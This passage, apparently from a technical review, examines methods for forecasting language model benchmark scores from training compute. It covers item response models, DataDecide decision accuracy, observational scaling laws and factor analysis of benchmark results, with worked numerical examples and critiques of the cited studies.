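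Discrimination makes this harder still. In the example, a model trained with 10²² FLOP has a 1.8 per cent chance of solving the hardest item. A discrimination of d = 2 and a difficulty of z = 3 give that figure, but so do d = 1, z = 5 and d = 4, z = 2. At 10²⁴ FLOP, these three versions of the item give chances of 50, 12 and 98 per cent, and the forecast for the whole benchmark is 84, 76 or 94 per cent. The versions differ slightly at lower compute, but their success rates are all below 1 per cent, so right-or-wrong answers from a few dozen small models could not distinguish between them.

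A bootstrap can combine these errors. Researchers draw a new set of models at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and run all five steps again. After several hundred rounds, the spread of the forecasts shows how uncertain they are. Drawing whole model families at a time is safer, because treating related models as independent makes the range too narrow. Takayama and Shimizu derived a faster formula for the standard errors of abilities and item parameters, but it also assumes that different models are independent. Neither method can detect a bend in the relationship between compute and ability that begins above the largest existing model's compute.

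### Putting compute inside the model

In a joint fit, each model's ability has a predictable part and a remainder:

θ = α + β log C + ε

where ε is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ. The software chooses α, β, τ and all the item parameters together to make the observed answers as probable as possible. Psychometricians call this latent regression. Unlike joint maximum likelihood, it takes compute into account.

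The main advantage of the joint fit is that its prior does not flatten the slope. In a two-stage fit, researchers often estimate abilities with a normal prior centred on zero, which pulls every estimate towards zero. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and the estimate from a model's answers alone has a standard error of 0.5. The most probable ability is then about 1/(1 + 0.5²), or 0.8, times that estimate. In the five-item example, this shrinkage reduces the slope from 1 to 0.8 and the forecast for 10²⁴ FLOP from 84 to 73 per cent. The joint fit centres each model's prior on the line, so noisy estimates move towards the line instead. Researchers can also avoid the problem in a two-stage fit by asking more questions or leaving out the prior.

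A joint fit can make a wrong compute link harder to detect. If the link is a straight line but ability actually rises along a curve, the software may hide part of the bend by changing the estimated difficulties of items that only the largest models solve. A two-stage fit estimates abilities from the answers alone, so researchers can plot them against compute and check for a bend before fitting the line.

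In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) jointly fitted data from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the logarithm of parameter count instead of compute. They also included the type of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into, for example, a chat model, and allowed for differences between the people and organisations that submitted models. Performance on each item depended on a general ability and on one specific to its benchmark. Fitting all the items at once would have been computationally infeasible, so they fitted the model repeatedly to random samples of items and combined the results.

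General ability rose by 1.05 units for every tenfold increase in parameters. To compare the stability of this slope with one based on raw scores, Hardy and colleagues calculated a reliability, β²/(β² + variance of β), where β is the slope. It is close to 1 when the slope hardly varies. The reliability was 0.97 for general ability, which means that the slope's standard deviation is about 18 per cent of the slope itself. For raw scores it was 0.53, which means that the standard deviation is almost as large as the slope.

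Part of the difference arises because raw scores respond to ability at rates that vary by benchmark. If a score rises by λ points per unit of ability, regressing it on model size estimates λβ instead of β, the slope of ability on model size. The same improvement in ability therefore looks faster on some benchmarks than on others. Benchmarks were the largest single source of variation in the raw-score slope, at 30 per cent. Hardy and colleagues caution that the two reliabilities are not directly interchangeable, because the raw-score figure includes variation between benchmarks and submitters that the other model had already accounted for.

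Hardy and colleagues set out to explain the leaderboard, not to predict larger models, though a stable slope among existing models is encouraging for forecasting. Parameter count is also a poor substitute for compute when models of the same size have trained on very different amounts of text. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to a forecasting tool. It uses a likelihood-based fit across model families and benchmarks, and includes a method for calculating prediction intervals for a model's performance.

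### The test in *Item Response Scaling Laws*

Truong and colleagues tested the two-stage fit on the problem of choosing training text for a large model. Training a large model on each candidate dataset would be expensive, so developers train small models instead and try to predict which dataset will be best for the large one.

The models came from a suite that Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained for this purpose in *DataDecide*. It covers 25 data mixtures, which differ in their sources or in how the same source was filtered. Each mixture has 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. All the models trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so compute ranges from about 9 × 10¹⁵ to 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The fixed ratio makes the link between ability and compute easier to fit, because models with the same compute also have the same size and amount of training text.

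Truong and colleagues used 6,612 checkpoints from this suite and 37,682 questions from 10 multiple-choice benchmarks. They randomly chose 5 mixtures for calibration and kept the other 20 for testing. For each test checkpoint, they estimated ability on each benchmark from 50 adaptively chosen questions. For each mixture, they then fitted a line to the smaller models and extended it to 1 billion parameters, adding larger models to the fit one size at a time. They repeated the procedure with five random splits of the mixtures and averaged the results.

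Fifty questions on each of ten benchmarks make 500 in total, or 1.3 per cent of the question pool. A new model therefore answers about 98.7 per cent fewer questions, slightly less than the 99.9 per cent reduction that Truong and colleagues give. But calibration required the models from five mixtures to answer every question. If each mixture had about the same number of checkpoints, the whole experiment needed roughly 21 per cent as many answers as a full evaluation. That share would fall if developers reused the calibrated questions for many more models.

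### Decision accuracy

Truong and colleagues judged the forecasts by decision accuracy, a measure that Magnusson and colleagues had introduced with the suite. This is the share of all pairs of data mixtures for which the forecast correctly predicts which one scores higher at the target size. With 20 test mixtures there are 190 pairs, so a forecast that orders 152 of them correctly has a decision accuracy of 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing.

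Truong and colleagues compared the item response method mainly with the loss-based method of Bhagia and colleagues, which predicts loss from compute and then score from loss. The loss-based method fits seven parameters for each combination of mixture and benchmark. The item response method fits only the slope and intercept of the line, once the shared item parameters are known. Truong and colleagues tested both methods on right-or-wrong answers and on the probability of the correct option, using one- and two-parameter versions of the item response model.

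The item response method worked best with probabilities and the Beta loss. On ARC Challenge, ARC Easy and MMLU, it matched the loss-based method with probabilities, and both beat the rest. On CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA, it was more reliable than all the alternatives. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it yielded no predictive trend.

The four wins were on benchmarks that Truong and colleagues describe as lower quality. One likely reason is that a line with two free parameters is less able to fit random noise than a curve with seven. That advantage matters less on cleaner benchmarks, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that calibration may not be worthwhile there if a developer only wants the total score.

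The comparison left out a simpler method, in which Magnusson and colleagues ranked the mixtures by the scores of models with 150 million parameters and assumed that the order would be the same at 1 billion. This got about 80 per cent of pairs right when they averaged over the ten benchmarks, and it used about 2 per cent of the target compute. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried made better decisions for the same compute, including the loss-based method that Truong and colleagues used as a baseline. The item response method beat that baseline on four benchmarks, but this does not show whether it is better than ranking small models.

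Unlike such a ranking, a fitted line estimates how fast each mixture improves, so it can in principle predict that a mixture that is behind at 150 million parameters will overtake another. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends of two mixtures cross, but found it hard to separate real crossings from noise. The high accuracy of the simple ranking suggests that few crossings happened between the small models and the target.

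### Why did three benchmarks fail?

Truong and colleagues attribute the failures to items that are too much alike. BoolQ's items vary little in difficulty or discrimination. The standard deviation of discrimination was 0.14 on BoolQ, compared with 0.61 on ARC Challenge. HellaSwag's items varied only slightly more, with standard deviations of 0.29 for difficulty and 0.30 for discrimination. Information per item was low at all abilities on BoolQ and HellaSwag but had a clear peak on ARC Challenge.

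Similar items are only part of the explanation. Fifty identical items would measure a model's ability very well if their discrimination was high and their difficulty was close to that ability. They become less useful when the models' abilities are spread far beyond the items' difficulty, as may happen in a suite whose compute varies by a factor of about 80,000, and they are of little use if their discrimination is low. The low information that Truong and colleagues measured therefore supports their explanation better than the narrow spread of the item parameters does.

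Low information makes ability estimates imprecise, and ranking mixtures requires high precision. Suppose two mixtures would produce abilities 0.2 apart at the target size. With a standard error of 0.1 on each forecast, the forecasts rank them correctly about 92 per cent of the time. With a standard error of 0.66, as in the five-item example, that falls to 58 per cent. This is why the fitted lines are not accurate enough to rank the mixtures on three of the ten benchmarks, even though Truong and colleagues found that ability rises in a straight line with log compute on all ten.

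The failure on BoolQ is unsurprising, because Magnusson and colleagues found that only checkpoints from the 1-billion-parameter runs could rank the mixtures on it better than trivially, so smaller models were almost no help. The failure on HellaSwag is harder to explain. Truong and colleagues call the benchmark extremely noisy and conclude that neither their method nor the loss-based one captures a reliable trend. Yet Magnusson and colleagues could predict the better mixture in more than 80 per cent of pairs on HellaSwag with 0.01 per cent of the target compute, by ranking small models according to the probability they gave to the correct answer. Those probabilities evidently contained a useful signal. It may have been lost because Truong and colleagues used only 50 questions, or because extending a line adds error that a direct ranking avoids.

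### A good ranking is not an accurate score

Decision accuracy depends only on the order of the predicted scores. If the forecast for every mixture were 20 points too high, decision accuracy could still be 100 per cent. Magnusson and colleagues also measured the error in points. When they fitted their standard loss-based method to all the models below 1 billion parameters, its accuracy forecasts for the largest models were off by 3.1 points on average. Two versions that predicted accuracy from training resources in one step were off by 17 and 42 points. Truong and colleagues assessed their forecasts for the largest models only by ranking.

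Their best method forecasts the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, not the share of correct answers (accuracy). They compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy. A developer who needs an accuracy figure would have to convert the forecast or use the version based on right-or-wrong answers, which was less reliable.

Decision accuracy barely tests the last step of this method's forecast, which converts predicted ability into a predicted score. All 20 test mixtures share the same item parameters, and when the discriminations are positive, the predicted score always rises with ability. The mixture with the higher predicted ability therefore gets the higher predicted score, whatever the shape of the curve relating the two. In the five-item example, raising the hardest item's difficulty from 3 to 4 lowers the forecast by 8 points but could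 not change the order of any two mixtures with given abilities. The item parameters affect the ranking only earlier, when they are used to estimate the small models' abilities.

A high decision accuracy does not guarantee a good choice either. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, notes that pairwise accuracy, a similar measure, counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, however large the gap between its two members. Suppose a forecast ranks the worst of the 25 mixtures first but orders the others perfectly. It gets only 24 of the 300 pairs wrong, a decision accuracy of 92 per cent, yet a developer who follows it will train on the worst data. This extreme case doesn't show how often such errors happen, but it is a reason to report how far the chosen mixture falls short of the best one.

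### Predicting hard questions from easy ones

Truong and colleagues tested the last step of the forecast in a separate experiment. They divided each benchmark into an easy half and a hard half by the average probability that all the checkpoints gave to the correct answer. They estimated each checkpoint's ability from the easy questions alone. They then predicted how scores on the hard half would rise with compute, using the calibrated parameters of the hard questions but not the test models' answers to them.

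The predicted curve was close to the real one on OpenBookQA, and also on ARC Challenge when Truong and colleagues estimated ability from ARC Easy. Prediction errors were generally small across the benchmarks and data mixtures. These results are the study's clearest evidence for the main advantage of an item response model, since a curve fitted to total scores on easy questions can't be adjusted for harder ones.

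The two ARC sets are a favourable case for transfer, because the abilities that Truong and colleagues estimated from them correlated at 0.99. Most other pairs of the ten benchmarks also correlated highly, with BoolQ the main exception. But the models varied enormously in compute, and in such a group any two tests on which larger models do better will correlate strongly. A high correlation also does not show that two tests share a scale, because doubling every ability on one test would not change the correlation. The close match between predicted and actual scores on ARC Challenge is stronger evidence of transfer.

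In their earlier draft, Truong and colleagues ran a similar test on 13 models and 13 benchmarks. For instance, they predicted how accurately Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, would answer hard factual questions, using the answers that 154 of its checkpoints gave to easy ones. The item response method had lower errors than a traditional curve, but the comparison was unfair to the curve. They had fitted it to the easy questions and applied it unchanged to the hard ones, so it was almost certain to predict scores that were too high.

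In all these transfer tests, the models already existed. To predict a large model's score on hard questions, Truong and colleagues used that model's answers to easy questions. An unbuilt model has no answers to use, so a forecaster must estimate its ability from its training compute. The transfer tests support the step from ability to score, while the ranking tests mainly concern the step from compute to ability. Neither set of tests measured the error of a complete forecast from compute to score.

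### Did the test hold out larger models?

Truong and colleagues split their data by mixture and don't mention excluding any model size from calibration, so the five calibration mixtures would have included models with 1 billion parameters, the target size. For each test mixture, the line extended from smaller models to a larger one, but the item difficulties came partly from models of that larger size.

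A developer planning a model larger than any in existence has no answers from comparably large models to help estimate how difficult the items are. In the five-item example, answers from other models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would quickly show whether the hardest item's difficulty was 3 or 4, which changes the forecast by 8 points. Models trained with at most 10²² FLOP would almost never solve the item in either case, so their answers would barely help distinguish the two.

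The *DataDecide* suite would allow a stricter test. Researchers could calibrate the items and fit the lines using only models with up to 150 million parameters, then compare predicted and actual accuracy at 1 billion parameters, in percentage points. This would test both the compute link and the item parameters across a roughly 50-fold increase in compute. In the published test, the longest fits came much closer to the target, since the suite's largest models used only about 2.3 times as much compute as its second-largest.

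Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs difficulties calibrated on the answers of earlier models, which restricts it to established benchmarks. Classical power laws extrapolate to unseen ranges of compute, and they regard their method as a complement to these traditional scaling laws. They add that difficulties from one evaluation setup may not apply in another. In the earlier draft, they compared difficulties from a public leaderboard with their own estimates from repeated sampling, and the two agreed well on only three of six benchmarks.

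Stanford HAI's news article *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) presents the method as a cheaper way to predict how the largest language models will scale, and suggests that it could save millions of dollars in training costs. Developers would still have to train the small models, though, because the saving demonstrated by Truong and colleagues was in the number of questions. The largest model in their pre-training test used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the study by Bhagia and colleagues used more than 200 times as much.

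## Can public benchmark scores replace controlled training runs?

In 2024, two years before Truong and colleagues' study, Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which use the public benchmark scores of about 100 existing models. Researchers can use these laws to study how performance on a task scales without training any models, even small ones.

Most open model families come in only three to five sizes, too few to fit a reliable curve to each family. Combining families gives many more data points, but families differ in efficiency, so combining them requires a common scale other than compute.

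### Three equations

Ruan and colleagues assume that a few factors, or dimensions of ability, account for a model's scores on all benchmarks. With three factors, θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, the first equation gives the score on a standard benchmark:

benchmark score ≈ average + w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃

Each benchmark has its own average and weights w, which are the same for every model. The second equation is a compute link for each factor:

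θ₁ ≈ α₁ + β₁ log C, and likewise for θ₂ and θ₃

Here every model family has its own intercepts and slopes. The third equation gives the score on the target task, the one the researcher wants to predict:

target score ≈ σ(u + v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ + v₃θ₃)

The numbers u and v are the same for all families. The fit also allows a small adjustment for the curve's floor, which most tasks did not need.

For a single family, substituting the second equation into the third gives an S-shaped curve in log compute, the same form that Owen fitted to all families at once. The new assumption is that families differ only in how they turn compute into ability, so two models with the same three abilities should get the same score on the target task even if they come from different families.

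### Principal component analysis

Ruan and colleagues estimated the factors with principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many correlated measurements in a few numbers. The table gives an example with four imaginary models and two benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | −22.4 | 0 |
| B | 70% | 50% | 22.4 | 0 |
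| C | 48% | 44% | 0 | 4.5 |
| D | 52% | 36% | 0 | −4.5 |

The method first subtracts each benchmark's average, here 50 and 40 per cent. It then finds the weighted sum of the two scores that varies most between models. The squares of the weights must add to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variation. The best weights in this example are 0.894 and 0.447. Model B is 20 points above average on the first benchmark and 10 above on the second, so its first component is 0.894 × 20 + 0.447 × 10, or 22.4.

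The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are −0.447 and 0.894, so it is high for models that do unusually well on the second benchmark compared with the first. The squared values in the table add up to 1,000 for the first component and 40 for the second. The first therefore explains 1,000/1,040, or 96 per cent, of the variance.

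The same weights convert components back into scores. Model B's score on the first benchmark is 50 + 0.894 × 22.4, which is 70. This has no benefit with two benchmarks, but if two or three components can reproduce the scores on eight, we can leave out the remaining components.

### Three components for eight benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues applied the method to 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families. The eight benchmarks were MMLU, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, TruthfulQA, HumanEval, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and XWinograd (language puzzles in several languages). The first component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance in scores, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent.

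The first component is a kind of weighted average of all eight benchmarks, with weights from 0.08 for TruthfulQA to 0.55 for GSM8K. Ruan and colleagues call it general capability. They did not rescale the benchmarks to have equal variance, so those with a wide spread of scores had more influence on the components.

The percentages also depend on which models are included. Among the models with known compute, the largest used almost 50,000 times as much as the smallest. Such a wide range strengthens the correlations between benchmarks, as it did in Truong and colleagues' data. Kearns argues that the first component is mostly a proxy for model size.

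### Restating ability as compute

Within each of 12 families, the first component rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a straight line explained more than 90 per cent of the variance. This fit is weak evidence of a linear trend for Llama 2, which has only three models, but stronger evidence for OPT, an older Meta family whose eight models span a roughly 500-fold range of compute.

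The slopes varied widely across families. A tenfold increase in compute raised the first component by 0.13 in OPT and by 0.52 in Llama 2. To put the families on a common scale, Ruan and colleagues estimated how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model, a measure they call Llama-2-equivalent FLOP.

A model's equivalent compute is the C at which the Llama 2 line, θ₁ = α₁ + β₁ log C, gives that model's first component, θ₁. The table shows this value, calculated from the published lines, for models trained with 10²³ FLOP. The intercepts are for compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP, so training with 10²³ FLOP corresponds to log₁₀ C = 2.

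| Family | Intercept α₁ | Slope β₁ | First component at 10²³ FLOP | Llama-2-equivalent FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | −0.52 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| Falcon | −0.44 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 | −0.92 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| CodeLlama | −1.29 | 0.58 | −0.13 | 3.3 × 10²² |
| OPT | −0.41 | 0.13 | −0.15 | 3.0 × 10²² |
| StarCoder | −0.60 | 0.19 | −0.22 | 2.2 × 10²² |

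By this measure, 10²³ FLOP of training gave Qwen1.5 about nine times as much Llama-2-equivalent compute as it gave OPT. CodeLlama and StarCoder have low values partly because they specialise in programming, which most of the eight benchmarks don't test.

To forecast scores, Ruan and colleagues use the weighted sum of all three components from the third equation instead of the first component alone. The weights depend on the target task, so a model's equivalent compute can differ between tasks. Converting to equivalent compute makes the graphs easier to read but does not change the predicted scores. It also gives an equivalent figure for models such as GPT-4, whose real training compute is not public.

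### Tests on stronger and later models

For the main tests, Ruan and colleagues estimated the principal components and fitted the method using only the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP), then predicted the scores of the other 30. As a baseline, they fitted a single S-shaped curve in log compute to all families.

The researchers published the fitted formulas as registered predictions when they released the paper in May 2024. They later applied these formulas, without refitting, to 20 models released between then and September, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B.

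The typical errors in the table are the square roots of the published mean squared errors, expressed in percentage points. The last two columns come from graphs that include the later models.

| Task | From benchmark scores | From compute | From benchmark scores, with later models | From compute, with later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 5 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Questions in Persian | 4 | 10 | 6 | 14 |
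| Three-digit subtraction | 13 | 27 | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 11 | 33 | 10 | 35 |
| GSM8K, answering directly | 3 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| GSM8K, with chain of thought | 7 | 19 | 8 | 21 |
| GSM8K, with chain of thought and five attempts | 7 | 19 | 8 | 21 |

Earlier researchers had called the first four tasks emergent, because small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. Ruan and colleagues argue that a smooth but steep curve can look like a sudden jump when only about five models span several orders of magnitude of compute. With dozens of models, the results followed S-shaped curves, and weak models were often enough to predict where scores would rise.

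For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value because many of the models used for fitting would otherwise already have had nearly perfect scores. They also left GSM8K out of the benchmarks used for prediction because it also tests arithmetic.

The other three rows concern ways to get better answers from an existing model. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before answering. The fitted curves imply that this raises accuracy on GSM8K by about 10 points for a model equivalent to Llama 2 7B and by about 43 points for one equivalent to Llama 2 70B. Sampling five chains of thought and taking the most common answer adds about 4 points for the smaller model and about 12 for the larger. A researcher who tested chain of thought only on small models would greatly underestimate its value, and the curves correct for this.

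Most of the errors changed little with the later models. This is good evidence against overfitting, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit models that did not exist yet. The main exception was GSM8K with direct answers, where the error nearly doubled but was still only 5 points.

### Predicting GPT-4's performance as an agent

Ruan and colleagues also predicted scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two benchmarks whose tasks require a model to take a series of actions. They used instruction-tuned models and held out the top-scoring 10 per cent on each benchmark for testing. These were GPT-4 and Claude 2 for AgentBench and GPT-4 alone for AgentBoard.

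The typical error was 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 points on AgentBoard. These results are impressive, but they come from only three predictions. When Ruan and colleagues instead held out 20 per cent of the models on AgentBench, the error rose to about 8 points and the method underestimated the stronger models' scores. Most of the standard scores for GPT-4 and Claude 2 also came from their developers' reports, which may have used different test procedures.

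### Where the predictions missed

The appendices contain several weaker results. The largest error was on a task that uses the International Phonetic Alphabet, where predictions had a typical error of 31 points on a 100-point scale. The typical error was 65 points for the compute baseline and 30 for a curve based on parameter count. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their standard benchmarks may not cover the abilities this task needs.

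Compute alone sometimes predicted performance better than the method based on benchmark scores. On three-digit subtraction with the usual compute limit, the error was 5 points for compute and 18 for the benchmark method. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the errors with chain of thought were 6 points for compute and 10 for the benchmark method. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging over many tasks may remove much of the noise that normally makes compute a poor predictor.

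The results also depended on where they divided weak models from strong ones. For the questions in Persian, they repeated the test, holding out from 5 to 60 per cent of the models. Across this range, the error with three components was about twice the error with compute, though a single component had a lower error than either.

The number of components mattered even more for three-digit subtraction. The typical error was about 60 points with one or two components, 13 with three and 22 with four. Ruan and colleagues chose three partly because it worked best in most of their experiments, so the errors on the original held-out models may be slightly too low. The test on later models avoids most of this problem because the number of components was already fixed.

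Some of the registered formulas are hard to interpret. In the formula for subtraction, a gain of 10 points on XWinograd, the multilingual pronoun-resolution test, multiplies the odds of success by about 31, while the same gain on MMLU multiplies them by only 1.2. Resolving pronouns in several languages is unlikely to help much with subtraction. The benchmarks are so strongly correlated that many combinations of weights fit the existing models about equally well. A formula with one of these combinations can work for new models that resemble the existing ones but fail badly for a model with an unusual mix of strengths.

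### What about a model that does not exist yet?

In all these tests, the method predicted a model's score on one task from its scores on other benchmarks. The forecast for GPT-4 on AgentBench, for instance, used GPT-4's scores of 86 per cent on MMLU and 87 per cent on HumanEval, so nobody could have made it before OpenAI trained the model. Ruan and colleagues revised the paper in July 2024 to emphasise that their predictions rest on benchmark scores, not training compute.

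The comparison with the compute baseline is therefore uneven, because the baseline received one number about each test model while the other method received up to eight test results. Unsurprisingly, a model's mathematics and programming scores predict its reasoning better than its compute does. The comparison shows that benchmark scores help predict other benchmark scores, but not that they help forecast the performance of a model that has not been built.

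Only the second equation, which links ability to compute, applies to a model without any scores. Its intercept and slope for each of the three components have to come from smaller models in the same family. Using another family's line could give badly wrong predictions, as the ninefold gap between Qwen1.5 and OPT suggests.

The lines for the second and third components also fit less well than the line for the first, which matters when a target depends heavily on those components. In the registered formula for subtraction, an error of 0.05 in the third component can move the forecast from 50 to 88 per cent.

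Ruan and colleagues came closest to testing a forecast from compute in a small experiment on single model families. They fitted curves directly from compute to score for Qwen1.5 on the two language tasks and for OPT on the two arithmetic tasks. In each family, the forecast was accurate for only one of the two tasks. They concluded that accurate extrapolation typically requires at least five models from the same family. A developer starting a new family would have to train those models, and the method was meant to avoid such controlled runs.

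Public scores can replace training runs when the question is, for example, whether a new prompting technique will still help stronger models that already exist. Ruan and colleagues say that their method mainly suits this kind of analysis and does not carry over directly to decisions about pre-training. The researcher still has to run the new task on some of the existing models. For GSM8K with chain of thought, 12 carefully chosen models gave a typical error of 11 points, compared with 7 for all 47 and 23 for one random selection of 12.

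In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use public scores to estimate what an unbuilt model could score with a given amount of pre-training compute and current post-training methods. They fit an S-shaped curve that about 98 per cent of models should fall on or below, instead of a line for each family. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated attainable score is 83 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems.

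Zhang and colleagues fitted these curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models on or below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. In mathematics, the score attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising. The tests covered only the range of compute shared by both periods, so they did not test extrapolation to larger models. The curve gives a likely upper limit for a planned model's score, and the model may score well below it.

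### How does this differ from an item response model?

Ruan and colleagues note that their method is related to item response theory, since both explain many test results with a few underlying abilities. But because their data consist of benchmark averages, the method has no item difficulties and cannot choose the most informative questions for a new model. It also needs every model's score on every benchmark, or a way to estimate the missing ones. Less than 1 per cent of the scores were missing, and they estimated these from the other scores.

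The components are also linear, while benchmark scores have floors and ceilings. Between the smallest and largest OPT models, HellaSwag scores rose from 31 to 76 per cent, but MMLU scores stayed near the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Between Llama 2 7B and 70B, HellaSwag rose by 10 points and MMLU by 26. A single ability could produce both patterns if HellaSwag is easier than MMLU. An item response model can represent this by giving the benchmarks different difficulties, but principal component analysis needs a second component to fit the curved relationship between their scores.

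The published second component has roughly this form, with a strongly negative weight for HellaSwag and positive weights for GSM8K and HumanEval, on which small models score close to zero. Ruan and colleagues interpret it as reasoning ability, but it could partly reflect the difference between easy and hard benchmarks. The near-zero scores may also explain some of OPT's shallow slope, because its models could hardly show any progress on the harder tests.

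Because benchmark scores have a ceiling, the relationship between compute and the first component can't stay a straight line at high compute. The line for Llama 2 gives a first component of about 1.8 at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Judging from the published weights and scores, a model that answered every question on all eight benchmarks correctly would reach only about 1.6, so the line must bend before that point. Ability in an item response model has no upper limit, so its relationship with compute can stay straight even as scores level off.

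The method also has no term for measurement error. If a model solves half of HumanEval's 164 problems, its score has a standard error of about 4 points, compared with 0.4 points on the much longer MMLU. Principal component analysis does not account for this difference. In the registered subtraction formula, a 4-point error on HumanEval changes a forecast from 50 per cent to 69 per cent.

Kearns argues that observational scaling laws overfit the benchmarks used to build them because they ignore measurement error. Kearns's alternative still links model size to ability, but treats each benchmark score as an imperfect measurement of ability. On Open LLM Leaderboard data, it predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than the approach based on observational scaling laws.

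## How many separate abilities do benchmark scores reveal?

Researchers have settled on one to five abilities, depending on the statistical method, the benchmarks and the range of models they included. Most of the item response models described so far give each language model a single ability, while Ruan and colleagues used three components to summarise eight benchmarks. The number matters for forecasting because each ability has to be linked to training compute separately.

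### Factor analysis

Factor analysis infers hidden abilities from the correlations between benchmark scores. With two abilities, or factors, it assumes

score = average + λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + error

where the loadings λ₁ and λ₂ measure how strongly the benchmark depends on each ability. Every benchmark has its own loadings and its own error variance. The error includes random noise and anything peculiar to one benchmark, such as an unusual answer format. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes this separation of shared from specific variation as the original purpose of the method.

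Suppose one ability affects three benchmarks, and we rescale the scores so that each benchmark has a variance of 1. The correlation is 0.72 between benchmarks 1 and 2, 0.63 between 1 and 3, and 0.56 between 2 and 3. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so the loadings must be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Squaring each loading gives the share of that benchmark's variance that comes from the ability, which is 81, 64 and 49 per cent, or 65 per cent on average.

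Principal component analysis has no error term, so its first component also includes some of the variation specific to each benchmark. On the same three benchmarks, the first component would explain 76 per cent of the variance.

Researchers often choose the number of factors with parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor in random data with the same number of models and benchmarks. They may also compare AIC and BIC, information criteria that reward good fit and penalise extra parameters.

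### The same data can give different factors

With two or more factors, the correlations do not determine what the factors are. The table gives two sets of loadings for two mathematics tests and two language tests.

| | General ability | Mathematics versus language | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading of each mathematics test | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Loading of each language test | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
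| Share of the variance explained by the pair | 66% | 34% | 50% | 50% |

Both pairs of factors imply the same correlations between the tests. Switching from one pair to the other is called rotation, and researchers usually choose the rotation that makes the factors easiest to interpret. A common choice, varimax, keeps the factors uncorrelated and favours loadings that are either large or close to zero. Oblique rotations allow the factors to correlate. Rotation can therefore make a dominant general factor disappear without changing how well the model fits.

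### Several abilities in an item response model

Item response models can also have several abilities. As *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) explains, each item then has a list of weights, one for each ability. With two abilities, the usual form is

probability of a correct answer = σ(d₁θ₁ + d₂θ₂ − b)

where d₁ and d₂ are the item's discriminations and b sets its overall difficulty. This version is compensatory, meaning that a high value of one ability can make up for a low value of the other. A noncompensatory model multiplies two separate chances of success:

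probability of a correct answer = σ(θ₁ − z₁) × σ(θ₂ − z₂)

In the compensatory model, a language model with both abilities at 1 has a 50 per cent chance of success on an item with d₁ = d₂ = 1 and b = 2. In the noncompensatory model, with z₁ = z₂ = 1 for the item, the chance is 25 per cent. For a language model with abilities of 3 and −1, the chance is still 50 per cent in the compensatory model but only 10 per cent in the noncompensatory one.

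### Early studies: three factors, then one

In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues were the first to apply factor analysis to language models in this way. They used 29 models and 34 tasks from HELM, a collection of benchmarks. Kearns reports that they found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The fit was poor by social science standards, as they expected with so few models. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count.

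*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found that a single factor explained 85 per cent of the variance in scores among 1,232 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Adding a second factor raised this only to 87 per cent. But Ilić kept just 22 of the 60 tests, dropping those on which too many models scored near chance, so a separate ability that only the hardest tests measure would have been difficult to detect.

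In a revised version, Ilić and Gignac (2024) removed redundant models, which left 591, and used 12 tests, including the mathematics problems of GSM8K. The general factor explained 66 per cent of the variance, less than in the earlier version, and they also found a weaker factor for reading and knowledge. They had expected four separate abilities below the general one, but the statistical model with that structure did not produce an interpretable solution.

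Ilić avoided varimax rotation in the 2023 study because it rules out a general factor by construction. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) applied it to the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions from the same leaderboard and reported three factors, stable across random splits of the data. The loadings followed the benchmarks the questions came from. The choice of rotation may explain much of the apparent disagreement between the two results.

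### A wide range of models strengthens the general factor

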